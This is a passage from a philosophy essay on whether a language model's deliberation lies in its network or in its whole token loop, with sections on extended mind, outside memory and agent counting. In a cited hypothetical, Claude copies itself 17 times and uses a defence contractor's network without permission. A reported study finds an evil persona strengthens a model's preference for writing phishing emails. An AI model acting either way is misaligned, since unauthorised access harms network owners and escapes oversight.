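A defender of the loop view can accept all these examples and reply that a loop is not sufficient for deliberation. It may not always be necessary either, since a single pass might be able to compare a few short tours, but it becomes necessary when a deliberation has too many dependent steps for one pass. Deliberation depends on what a system is actually doing rather than on which programs it could run, so a universal system need not be deliberating. A laptop displaying a photograph, for example, is universal but isn't deciding anything.

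On this reply, a system deliberates only if it meets four conditions:

1. Representation: it represents at least two options.
2. Evaluation by content: a general procedure assesses the options by features that matter to the question, so a relevant change in an option can change its assessment.
3. Openness: no option wins before the evaluation is complete, and a later result can displace an early favourite.
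4. Decisiveness: the conclusion depends on the evaluation and would have been different if the evaluation had favoured another option.

The conditions other than openness spell out the working definition. Openness excludes systems that choose first and justify the choice afterwards, like a model whose answer is settled before it starts writing. It requires less than Sloman's meta-management, since a program that stores the shortest tour found so far, and replaces it when it finds a shorter one, is open even if it cannot detect that it is wasting time.

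The loop view also requires some of this work to be done through the text. A system that met all four conditions entirely in its hidden states would deliberate, but it would not support the loop view.

### Five systems and a closed bridge

Suppose the bridge between shops Q and R closes, and the detour increases the distance between them from 3 to 20. The tour H-P-Q-R-H now covers 37 and H-P-R-Q-H covers 44. The shortest is now H-Q-P-R-H, which avoids the bridge and still covers 31. A driver who always heads for the nearest unvisited shop would still choose H-P-Q-R-H, so the closure also shows that this rule can miss the shortest tour.

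| System | Represents options | Evaluates them by content | Stays open | Evaluation decides | Text carries the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency generator | no | no | no | no | no |
| Hand-coded machine with a tape | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, on its tape |
| Model writing filler | perhaps, in hidden states | perhaps | perhaps | perhaps | no |
| Reasoning model | yes | if it works out the totals | if it has not already settled | if it relies on the totals | in those runs |
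| Model copying a user's steps | only by repeating them | no | no | no | no |

The word-frequency generator is a 4-gram model whose table holds statistics from ordinary prose. At the end of the first sum, its output depends only on "+ 8 =", so it writes a number that often follows those symbols, however long the detour is. The 4-gram model that imitates a Turing machine is the same kind of device, but its table contains a translated computer and its loop works differently. So we can't tell whether a system deliberates just by knowing what kind of device it is.

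The hand-coded machine is the awkward case for the loop view. Its program lists the three tours, adds up the distances, stores the shortest so far and prints it at the end. When the bridge closes, it switches to H-Q-P-R-H. It meets every condition, so on this view a program of perhaps twenty lines deliberates about routes. Buckner's stricter standard would exclude the machine because it has no perception or lasting goals, but it would also exclude many language models. A defender of the loop view who denies that the machine deliberates needs a further condition that language models meet and the machine does not.

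It seems better to accept that the machine deliberates. The working definition describes a job, which the machine does, and does not require understanding or consciousness. The conditions still rule out most controllers with notepads. A thermostat that logs the temperature has no options to compare, and the tape machine would fail if its program always sent the driver to the nearest shop.

A model that writes only dots might still detect the detour and change its answer. If it does, the comparison took place in its hidden states and the cache, which would support the network view.

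The reasoning model's result can vary from one run to the next. It may add up the new totals and choose the tour that covers 31 in one run, but in another it may choose a tour at once and then write out totals that had no effect on the choice.

The copying model can produce the same text as a reasoning model. Suppose the user worked out the six lines before the bridge closed and asks the model to repeat them. It will recommend H-P-Q-R-H. If the user had mistakenly written 99 as the first total, the model would copy the 99 and still recommend that tour. In mixed cases, the user does some of the evaluation and the loop does the rest, as when the user supplies the three totals and the model picks the smallest.

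### Whether the network meets the conditions by itself

A defender of the network view can cite these results as support. The reasoning model and the copying model differ in what the network does with the text, and so do a real network and a giant table. The sampler works the same way in all these cases. If the network determines whether a system meets the conditions, then the network seems to be what deliberates.

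One answer distinguishes having a capacity from carrying out an activity. Block draws a related distinction between capacities and dispositions: someone who is paralysed is not disposed to act intelligently but still has the capacity to do so. He suggests that a capacity must be specified by what a system would do given certain internal states as well as certain inputs. A network saved on a disk has capacities in roughly this sense, because it would add up the distances if someone ran it on the right text.

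Deliberation, by contrast, is a process that begins, goes through stages, and can stop halfway. For the driver's model, the stages include writing "20" and reading it back many passes later. The parameters explain why the model can go through these stages, but they don't change as it does so. So even if the network alone has the capacity to deliberate, the activity can still involve more than the network.

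The distinction in this answer shows that deliberation can extend beyond the network, but not that the whole loop deliberates. Someone could accept that deliberation runs through the text and still say that only the network deliberates, just as only the violinist plays, even though the playing involves the violin.

The Percepta transformer is a better reply to the claim that the network makes the difference. Its network stays the same, and the program in the text determines whether the system adds two numbers or searches for a Sudoku solution. If whatever makes the difference is what deliberates, then the text deliberates here, which nobody believes. Comparing two systems that differ only in the network or only in the text points to whichever part differs, so such comparisons cannot identify what deliberates.

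Ordinary language models fall between these extremes. They have general procedures in their parameters, but take the question, and sometimes the method, from the text. Compiling programs directly into a transformer's weights, as Tzamos suggests, can shift this balance. A Sudoku solver compiled this way could try the same digits in the same order, but its procedure would now be inside the network.

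### Training on whole solutions

Pretraining does not depend on the loop, because the network learns to predict the next token in existing text and doesn't have to read back its own output. Reinforcement learning does depend on the loop. It rewards models such as DeepSeek-R1 for whole solutions with the right final answer, and an early token can contribute to that success only through its effect on later passes. Lewandowski and colleagues describe such models as searching for better prompts, where a chain of thought is a prompt that the model writes for itself.

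A defender of the loop view can argue that this training gives the written steps a function, much as the heart has the function of pumping blood. The network writes certain kinds of steps because similar ones helped later passes reach correct answers. If so, the network would be a component that training has fitted to a larger system, and it would be misleading to call the text its tool.

This is a good reason to study the network and its text together, but it does not establish that they deliberate as one system. Years of practice fit a violinist's hands to a violin, but they don't make the violin part of the violinist. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so it does not remove steps that contribute nothing. DeepSeek-R1 often kept writing after its answer was predictable. A system can also be fitted to its loop without deliberating. Every token in the Percepta transformer's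 trace is there for later passes to use, even when the program only adds 3 and 5.

Training history is also at most indirect evidence about what a system is doing now. If an engineer happened to type in the same parameters by hand, the resulting model would write the same text and use it in the same way. It would be strange to conclude that the trained model deliberates and the hand-typed one does not, though some philosophers think that functions depend on history and could say that the hand-typed model's steps have no function.

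### Whether a chain of associations can be an inference

Evaluating an option by its content seems to require inference. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they probably associate thoughts rather than infer. In a typical inference, someone moves from one belief to another that it supports, such as from the belief that it rained last night to the belief that the ground is wet. An association links thoughts without that support, as when the thought of Paris brings France to mind.

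They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum to show how the two differ. Someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits. Afterwards the smell causes nausea, even if the person learns that the cause was poison in the fish and not lutefisk itself. Reasons do not break an association, but it weakens through extinction, when the two things repeatedly occur apart, or through counterconditioning, when one of them acquires a new positive or negative value.

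Gottlieb and colleagues use this as a test and consider four ways to change what a language model does:

- Further pretraining works by extinction. A model that has only ever read "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop writing "furiously" after "sleep" once it has trained on Wikipedia.
- Fine-tuning with human ratings works by counterconditioning, because a low score gives the response a negative value.
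- Changing the temperature affects every transition at once, so it reveals nothing about any particular one. They compare this to stimulating a brain with electrodes.
- Chatting looks like giving the model reasons, but the weights stay frozen. On the main theories of motivation, a reason can move someone only if they believe it. Any beliefs that the model has would be stored in its weights, so a user's message cannot become one of them.

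The argument about chatting assumes something close to the network view. If the thinker is the whole loop, the context is part of the thinker and changes with every token. A written total of 31 could then guide the next step as a premise without any change in the weights. Gottlieb and colleagues count both standing beliefs and passing judgements as thoughts, and even on the network view a passing judgement would not need to be stored in the weights.

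The test also seems to misclassify some systems. The Percepta transformer follows the formal rules of a programming language. Its developers could change one of those rules by retraining it, but not by arguing with it. By this test, its transitions would probably count as associations, although they depend entirely on formal rules. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that such a machine has no mental states, and that they were discussing only transitions between mental states. But then the test cannot show whether a language model's transitions follow rules.

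Even if they are right about each forward pass, it does not follow that a chain of passes only associates. A child recalls 7 × 8 = 56 by association, but is calculating when she uses such facts to multiply 37 by 48 on paper. The 2,027 rules are a more extreme example. Each one only links a pair of symbols to what comes next, yet together they can run any program, including one that derives conclusions by the rules of logic.

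Whether such a chain is an inference depends on the account of inference, and Gottlieb and colleagues discuss three. According to Paul Boghossian, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. A model might write "so the shortest tour is H-P-Q-R-H", but it could produce the word "so" out of habit, without taking the premises to support the conclusion. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require a formal rule built into the system's architecture. In the queue, the rules of the simulated program are in the text, so the chain meets this requirement only if the text counts as part of the architecture. The loop view and the network view disagree about something close to this. Buckner rejects the sharp division between association and inference, and treats inference as a refined kind of association. His example is a group of lions that do not usually hunt giraffes but have learned to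 attack those stuck in a sandy riverbed. On this account, a chain of associations could easily be an inference.

Gottlieb and colleagues also describe a case in which part of a system infers and the whole does not. The early visual system makes inferences about distant objects, but we would not say that the person makes them. The child's multiplication suggests that the reverse can also happen, and that a whole process can be a calculation even though each step is only recall. For the driver's route, a chain of recalled sums can meet the second condition, which requires only that the totals respond to the distances in a general way.

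### Deliberating more or less

If inference differs from association only by degree, deliberation may also come in degrees. Sloman thought that no single boundary was correct, and each of the four conditions can hold to a greater or lesser extent. A model can consider two tours or ten, and it can use the distances but overlook a note that shop Q closes at noon.

Højer proposes two measures that could help with the second condition. One is how much a model's output changes when someone rewrites its input without changing the logic:

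V(κ(·|x), κ(·|t(x))) ≤ ε

Here κ(·|x) is the model's probabilities after context x, t is the rewriting, and V is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. For example, the order in which the user lists the distances should make no difference. If a model gives H-P-Q-R-H a probability of 90% with one order and 70% with another, ε must be at least 0.2.

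The other measure concerns rules of inference. If y follows from x by some rule, then

κ(y|x) ≥ 1 − δ,

so δ limits how often the model can break the rule. A model that completes "the smallest of 20, 27 and 31 is" with "20" 98% of the time has a δ of at least 0.02.

Højer does not regard a low score on these measures as evidence of reasoning, because nothing in a model's training guarantees logical consistency. But people are inconsistent too. They often choose differently when the same options are worded differently, so few people would count as reasoning if it required perfect consistency.

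Højer defines both measures for a single prediction, and they could give different results if applied to the final answers of a whole loop. In Xue and colleagues' letter-counting task, for example, the order of the letters mattered less when the models could write before answering, which modestly supports the loop view.

Treating deliberation as a matter of degree also brings back a milder version of the original objection, because almost anything might then deliberate slightly. How serious this is depends on how we combine the conditions. If we averaged the scores, a model that copied a user's six lines might get some credit for the options it had written down. If we multiplied them, a zero on any condition would make the total zero, so the copying model and the thermostat would both score zero. Multiplying fits the working definition better, since listing options without evaluating them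 isn't deliberation even to a small degree.

The hand-coded machine would still score highly, because it compares every tour and makes no arithmetic mistakes. But it can choose only among tours, whereas a reasoning model that learns about the closed bridge might also consider skipping shop R or waiting until tomorrow.

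## Where the loop ends and who is deliberating

Besides writing totals in its context, a model planning the driver's route might send the sums to a calculator, look up road closures with a search engine, save notes in a file, ask another model, or receive a correction from the user. If the written totals are part of the deliberation because the model produces and uses them, a defender of the loop view has to say whether these other contributions are too. It is also harder to say who is deliberating when the deliberation involves several tools, models or conversations.

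### Cognitive bloat

If a mind can include a notebook, it may be hard to find a principled limit on what else it includes. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat. Trott raises it for language models in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*. If a model can use a search engine, does the system include every page the engine has indexed? If the model can run Python code, does the system include all of Python? A causal connection cannot be enough to make something part of the system, because most things have some causal connection with most other things.

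Clark and Chalmers's conditions of constant access and automatic trust would exclude most web pages, but they would admit a calculator that a model always uses without checking its output. Rupert would count only an integrated system that persists from one task to the next. The network and the sampler persist, but the context usually disappears with the conversation, so Rupert's limit prevents bloat by giving up the loop view's main claim. A defender of the loop view can reply that a deliberation, unlike a person, does not have to persist between tasks.

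Trott suggests defining the system separately for each operation. When someone uses a computer, the brain, the body and some parts of the computer form a temporary cognitive system. Similarly, a model answering a question with a search engine would form a system with the calls it makes and the pages it reads, but not with the rest of the web. This keeps the system small, but it does not separate the parts of the thinking from what the thinking is about. A page about road closures would count as part of the system, even though it seems to be something the model thinks about.

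### Changing the part and changing the whole

Craver's test for the parts of a mechanism could draw this distinction without first defining thinking. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, explains it with a mouse that finds its way through a maze while its hippocampus, a region of the brain, builds a map. The smaller activity is a constituent of the larger one if and only if it meets two conditions:

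1. Parthood: the smaller activity takes place within the region of space and time that the larger one occupies.
2. Mutual manipulability: an intervention on the smaller activity can change the larger one, and an intervention on the larger one can change the smaller one.

The intervention on the smaller activity must affect the larger one only through the smaller one.

The philosopher David Kaplan applied this test to an experiment in which people copying a pattern of coloured blocks kept looking back at the original instead of memorising it. Setting them the task changed their eye movements, and making them keep their gaze on one spot slowed the copying, so Kaplan counts the eye movements as part of the process. Gravity fails the test because it can affect the copying but the copying cannot affect it. Objects that people merely look at fail for the same reason.

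The table applies the second condition to the driver's model, assuming that the model uses what it reads.

| Contribution | Can changing it change the recommended tour? | Can changing the deliberation change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distances the user typed at the start | yes | no |
| A total the model wrote | yes | yes, because other tours have other totals |
| A calculator's addition | yes | yes, because the model sends other sums |
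| A file or web page that the model only reads | yes | no |
| The search that finds the page | yes | yes, because the model searches for something else |
| A note the model saved in a file | yes | yes |
| A correction from the user during the conversation | yes | yes, because the user objects to something else |

The context contains both the user's distances and the model's totals, but only the totals pass this test. A defender of the loop view who relies on the test therefore cannot count the whole context as part of the deliberation, because some of it is only input.

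The test applies to activities rather than devices. What the model writes determines which numbers a calculator adds, but doesn't change how it adds them. Likewise, the network's parameters stay fixed while its activity varies from pass to pass. Anyone who excludes the calculator because its circuits never change would have to exclude the network too.

More surprisingly, the user's correction passes. Suppose the model recommends H-P-Q-R-H and the user replies that the bridge between Q and R is closed. The reply changes the recommendation. If the model had recommended H-Q-P-R-H, which avoids the bridge, the user might not have mentioned the closure. This makes sense if the larger activity is a conversation in which two parties choose a route together. But if the larger activity is the model's own deliberation, the user's reply is outside it and fails the parthood condition. So someone has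 to specify the whole before the test can identify its parts, and the two views disagree about what the whole is. A defender of the network view can say that the whole consists only of forward passes.

Another difficulty is that Craver distinguishes constitution from causation, and a written "20" seems to be a cause of the answer, since it comes first. But the answer is only the last stage of the deliberation, so the "20" can cause the answer and still be part of the deliberation. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* argues that the test is inadequate if it covers only dependence between a part and a whole at a single moment. This matters for a loop because one pass can write a total that a much later pass uses.

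The test also admits too much. When a person walks out of a maze, their leg movements pass the test, but nobody would call this an interesting case of extended cognition. Krickel therefore adds that a cognitive part must be "behavior unspecific", or roughly, not tied to one kind of behaviour. This requirement might exclude the program that displays the driver's answer on a screen but keep the totals, which would matter just as much if the model booked the trip instead of describing it.

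But the extra condition doesn't seem to exclude a data centre's cooling fans. They run regardless of what the model is writing, they may speed up when it works harder, and the chips will overheat if they stop. A better restriction for deliberation is that changing the part can change which option wins through what the part contributes to the comparison. A wrong total or a faulty addition can do this. A fan can stop the comparison, but it contributes no information about the tours.

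### Files and fast memory

Two papers from 2026 use the extended-mind thesis to argue that a model's outside memory can be part of the reasoner. *The Library Theorem* treats the context as a page of limited size and asks how many pages a model has to read to find one item in a store of N pages. Without an index, it may have to read all of them, and the average is (N + 1)/2. With a tree-shaped index that lists b entries on each index page, it needs at most

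⌈log<sub>b</sub> N⌉ + 1

reads. For a million pages and 100 entries per index page, this is 4 reads instead of about 500,000. The advantage builds up when an agent keeps saving and looking up its own results. Over T steps, the total amount of reading grows roughly with T<sup>2</sup> without an index and with T log T with one.

Mainen tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini to look up random codes, stored ten to a page. With 500 codes, the model read a median of 21 pages without an index and one page with an index. When Mainen shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%. Craver's test requires this kind of intervention, and the drop in accuracy shows that the model was using the index.

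The model sometimes did not use an index when the store contained encyclopedia facts it might have learned in training. With 200 facts and a two-level index, accuracy was 27%. In most runs the model never opened a page of facts, and 22 of the 30 runs ran out of tokens. Mainen attributes this to familiarity, because the model did well with the same kind of index for random codes and plain numbers. But the model also got every answer right when the 200 facts had a simpler index, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation.

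Mainen argues that a file store does the same job as a larger context, so by the parity principle it is part of the reasoner. This extends the loop view to files, but only for someone who already accepts that the context is part of the reasoner. The theorems do not support that assumption, because they apply equally to a person in a library, where the catalogue saves the same number of steps whether or not it is part of the reader's mind. Mainen also recommends that ordinary code follow the index instead of the model, which makes the store less like Otto's notebook. Smart's objection to Digital Andy, whose passages an app selected, would also apply unless the model at least decided when to search.

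Khan and Lipizzi base their case on speed. In their test of repeated actions, a model had to sort 24 security alerts, half of them reworded repeats. It could see only the last four exchanges. Before each investigation, code checked the store for an earlier match, but memory could take only 100 milliseconds per turn.

| Added delay per lookup | Repeated investigations, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
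| 15 ms | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 4.0 to 4.4 |
| 50 ms | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 7.2 |

The ranges cover the averages for two models. The answers from the store were equally accurate at every speed, so the extra mistakes came from checks that the code had no time to make. But the agent did almost as well when it retrieved the store's contents just once, at the start of each turn. It then repeated only 0.4 to 0.6 investigations on average, so it hardly needed constant access on this task.

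Khan and Lipizzi count the store as working memory only in the alerts experiment, where the code checked it before every investigation there was time for. The store passes Craver's test there, because its answers affect what the agent does and the agent's actions affect what is in the store. But the code, not the model, relies on the store, and the code blocks investigations that the model has already chosen. The loop view can accept this, because it already counts the program that adds tokens to the context as part of the deliberator. On the network view, the code is outside the deliberator, more like a colleague who stops the model from repeating its work.

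### Candidates for the deliberator

Philosophers usually ask which thing associated with a language model could have a mind, or which thing users are talking to. Their answers are also candidates for what deliberates. Beckmann and Butlin describe four that Chalmers considers:

- The model is the abstract function that the architecture and weights define. Chalmers rejects it because an abstract function need not exist anywhere in the world, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently from one context to another.
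- A hardware instance is a particular machine running the model. But one conversation may move between several machines, and one machine may handle many conversations at once.
- A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- A thread is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before, even if the model changes.

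In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the view that we talk to threads. He calls the things we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and ties them to the memory of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin prefer virtual instances. Because a new model has to build its own cache, they conclude that a conversation that switches models probably contains two minds, one after the other.

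In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) propose a different candidate: the character a user talks to, which they argue exists in the shared workspace of the conversation and not inside any model. Their argument relies on interpretationism, the theory that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to predict its behaviour. In the film *Cast Away*, Chuck talks to a volleyball called Wilson. Attributing beliefs to Wilson doesn't help predict what it will do, since the ball moves only when something pushes it. But a chatbot's character responds, so two users could test their predictions about it and come to agree.

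A game of Dungeons & Dragons is a harder comparison. We can predict what happens in the game by attributing desires to a ruthless queen, but we can also do so by attributing desires to the person playing her, which assumes fewer minds. Keeling and Street reply that a chatbot's character, unlike the queen, has no coherent mind playing it. They also argue that a character can survive a change of model, as the Dread Pirate Roberts does in *The Princess Bride* when several men take turns at being him.

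This may be a good account of who the user is talking to, but it does not settle whether anything has deliberated, because the working definition of deliberation depends on how a system reaches its conclusion. Block's table of stored conversations could produce the same text as a language model, so attributing beliefs to the character in that text would predict the text equally well. But the table would look up its replies without comparing options. Keeling and Street also leave open whether interpretationism is true.

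Characters could still affect how a system deliberates. Beckmann and Butlin report that Gilg and colleagues found a pattern in a model's hidden states that tracks the model's preference for a task. The pattern was weak for writing a phishing email when the model acted as its usual assistant, but strong when it took on an evil persona. The same network may therefore evaluate the same options differently depending on which character it plays.

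The candidates give different counts in three cases:

| Candidate | A second model takes over | The same model restarts from a summary | Many copies of one model share results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | two | one | one |
| Hardware instance | depends on the machines | depends on the machines | depends on the machines |
| Virtual instance | two | one or two | one for each copy |
| Thread | one | one, if a summary is enough to continue it | unclear |
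| Character | one, if the second model keeps it up | one, if the summary preserves it | unclear |

### When another model takes over

Suppose one model lists the driver's three tours and works out the first two totals, 20 and 27. The service then switches to another model, which works out the third total, 31, compares all three and recommends H-P-Q-R-H. Neither model did all of this work, but under the working definition it was still one deliberation, because the conclusion depended on all three evaluations.

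If Beckmann and Butlin are right, two minds may have contributed to the deliberation. It could still be a single deliberation, just as two accountants on successive shifts can complete one calculation. The thread is then the best candidate for the system that carried out the whole deliberation, even if the thread isn't a single mind.

Birch compares chatbots to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. Each doctor reads the notes, but the notes do not make them the same doctor. Keeling and Street reply that the comparison fails when the same model continues on another machine, because the second doctor would then be an exact duplicate of the first. Birch's comparison works better when the model changes, but even two quite different doctors can reach one diagnosis if the second uses the tests the first recorded.

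The second model can use only what the first one wrote. If the first had detected that shop Q closes at noon but had not yet mentioned it, the second would have to detect it again. Changing models is a possible test of the loop view. If the conclusion usually stayed the same after a change of model, but changed when the inherited totals were altered, the deliberation would be happening through the written steps. The Qwen Pilot Team came close to this test by having two models write parts of the same solution, although its experiment was testing which tokens mattered.

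### When a summary replaces the context

Agents that work for a long time can run out of context. One solution is to replace the full text with a summary and continue from there. The weights stay the same and the text changes, which is the reverse of what happens when a second model takes over. The cache changes too, since the network builds the new one from the summary.

A good summary of the driver's problem might give all three tours and their totals. If it gave only the winning tour, the agent could still continue deliberating, but it would have to redo the comparison if the bridge closed. Only what is in the summary carries over, including any mistakes. Someone who thinks that a virtual instance depends on the continuity of its internal states could say that a new instance begins at the restart, although the model has not changed.

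Khan and Lipizzi provide some evidence that repeated copying can preserve information. When they extended their five-fact test to 25 turns, the models that restated the facts in every reply copied them 24 times and still recalled all five in every run. But five facts are much easier to copy than a long argument, in which the reasons for rejecting an option may matter as much as the option chosen.

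### Groups of agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that agents increasingly work in groups on a single task. The model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 agents.

Arbel and colleagues also show how hard it is to count the agents in such groups. In their imagined case, the Claude app offers to improve a slow internet connection, and the user accepts. Claude makes 17 copies of itself and also uses models from other companies, and the group ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Claudes could be one agent or 18. Penalising the right agent requires an answer, and Arbel and colleagues want the law to distinguish agents by their stable, coherent goals.

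Shared goals are a poor test of who is deliberating together. Jurors can deliberate as a group even if they want different verdicts, and a thousand agents with the same goal may never exchange a result. Chalmers's threads don't fit large groups well either, because threads are sequences, and an agent in a large group may send its result to a hundred others or combine results from a hundred.

It is more useful to ask how the agents use each other's work. Suppose 10,000 agents each look for a proof on their own, and a program accepts the first correct one. Each agent may deliberate, but the group only chooses among finished proofs. Suppose instead that one agent's partial result changes what the others try, and their failures change what it tries next. Some of the comparison now happens between agents, and no single context has to contain all of it. The loop view extends naturally to this second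 group because the shared results guide later work, as written steps do in a single chain.

### Crediting a model or a system

It is easier to identify the system that has an ability than the one that deliberates. Trott distinguishes a language model from an "LLM-equipped software tool", which combines a model with other programs. A model with a calculator is likely to be better at arithmetic than the same model without one. Someone who wants to use a model as a mathematics tutor needs to know which of the two produced the good results, and can't learn this from the claim that "language models can do arithmetic".

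In the alerts test of outside memory, the models recognised only about 5 of the 12 repeats on their own, but with a fast store the agent investigated none of them twice, so the ability to avoid repeated work belonged to the whole system. In the random-code test, GPT-4o-mini needed a median of 21 reads to find one of 500 codes on sorted pages, while the newer GPT-5.4 needed 5. With an index, both needed one, so a test that supplied the index would not have shown the large difference between the models.

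Trott defines a plain language model as only the components that divide a text into tokens, process them and predict the next one. Strictly speaking, this excludes the sampler and the repeated cycle. Even the ability to track five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps then probably belongs to the loop, not the model.

This gives the loop view only limited support, because a defender of the network view can credit the loop with the ability and still say that only the network deliberates. Credit for an ability also depends on how much of the system was running. If 10,000 agents found a proof by sharing their results, it would be a mistake to expect one agent to find it alone.
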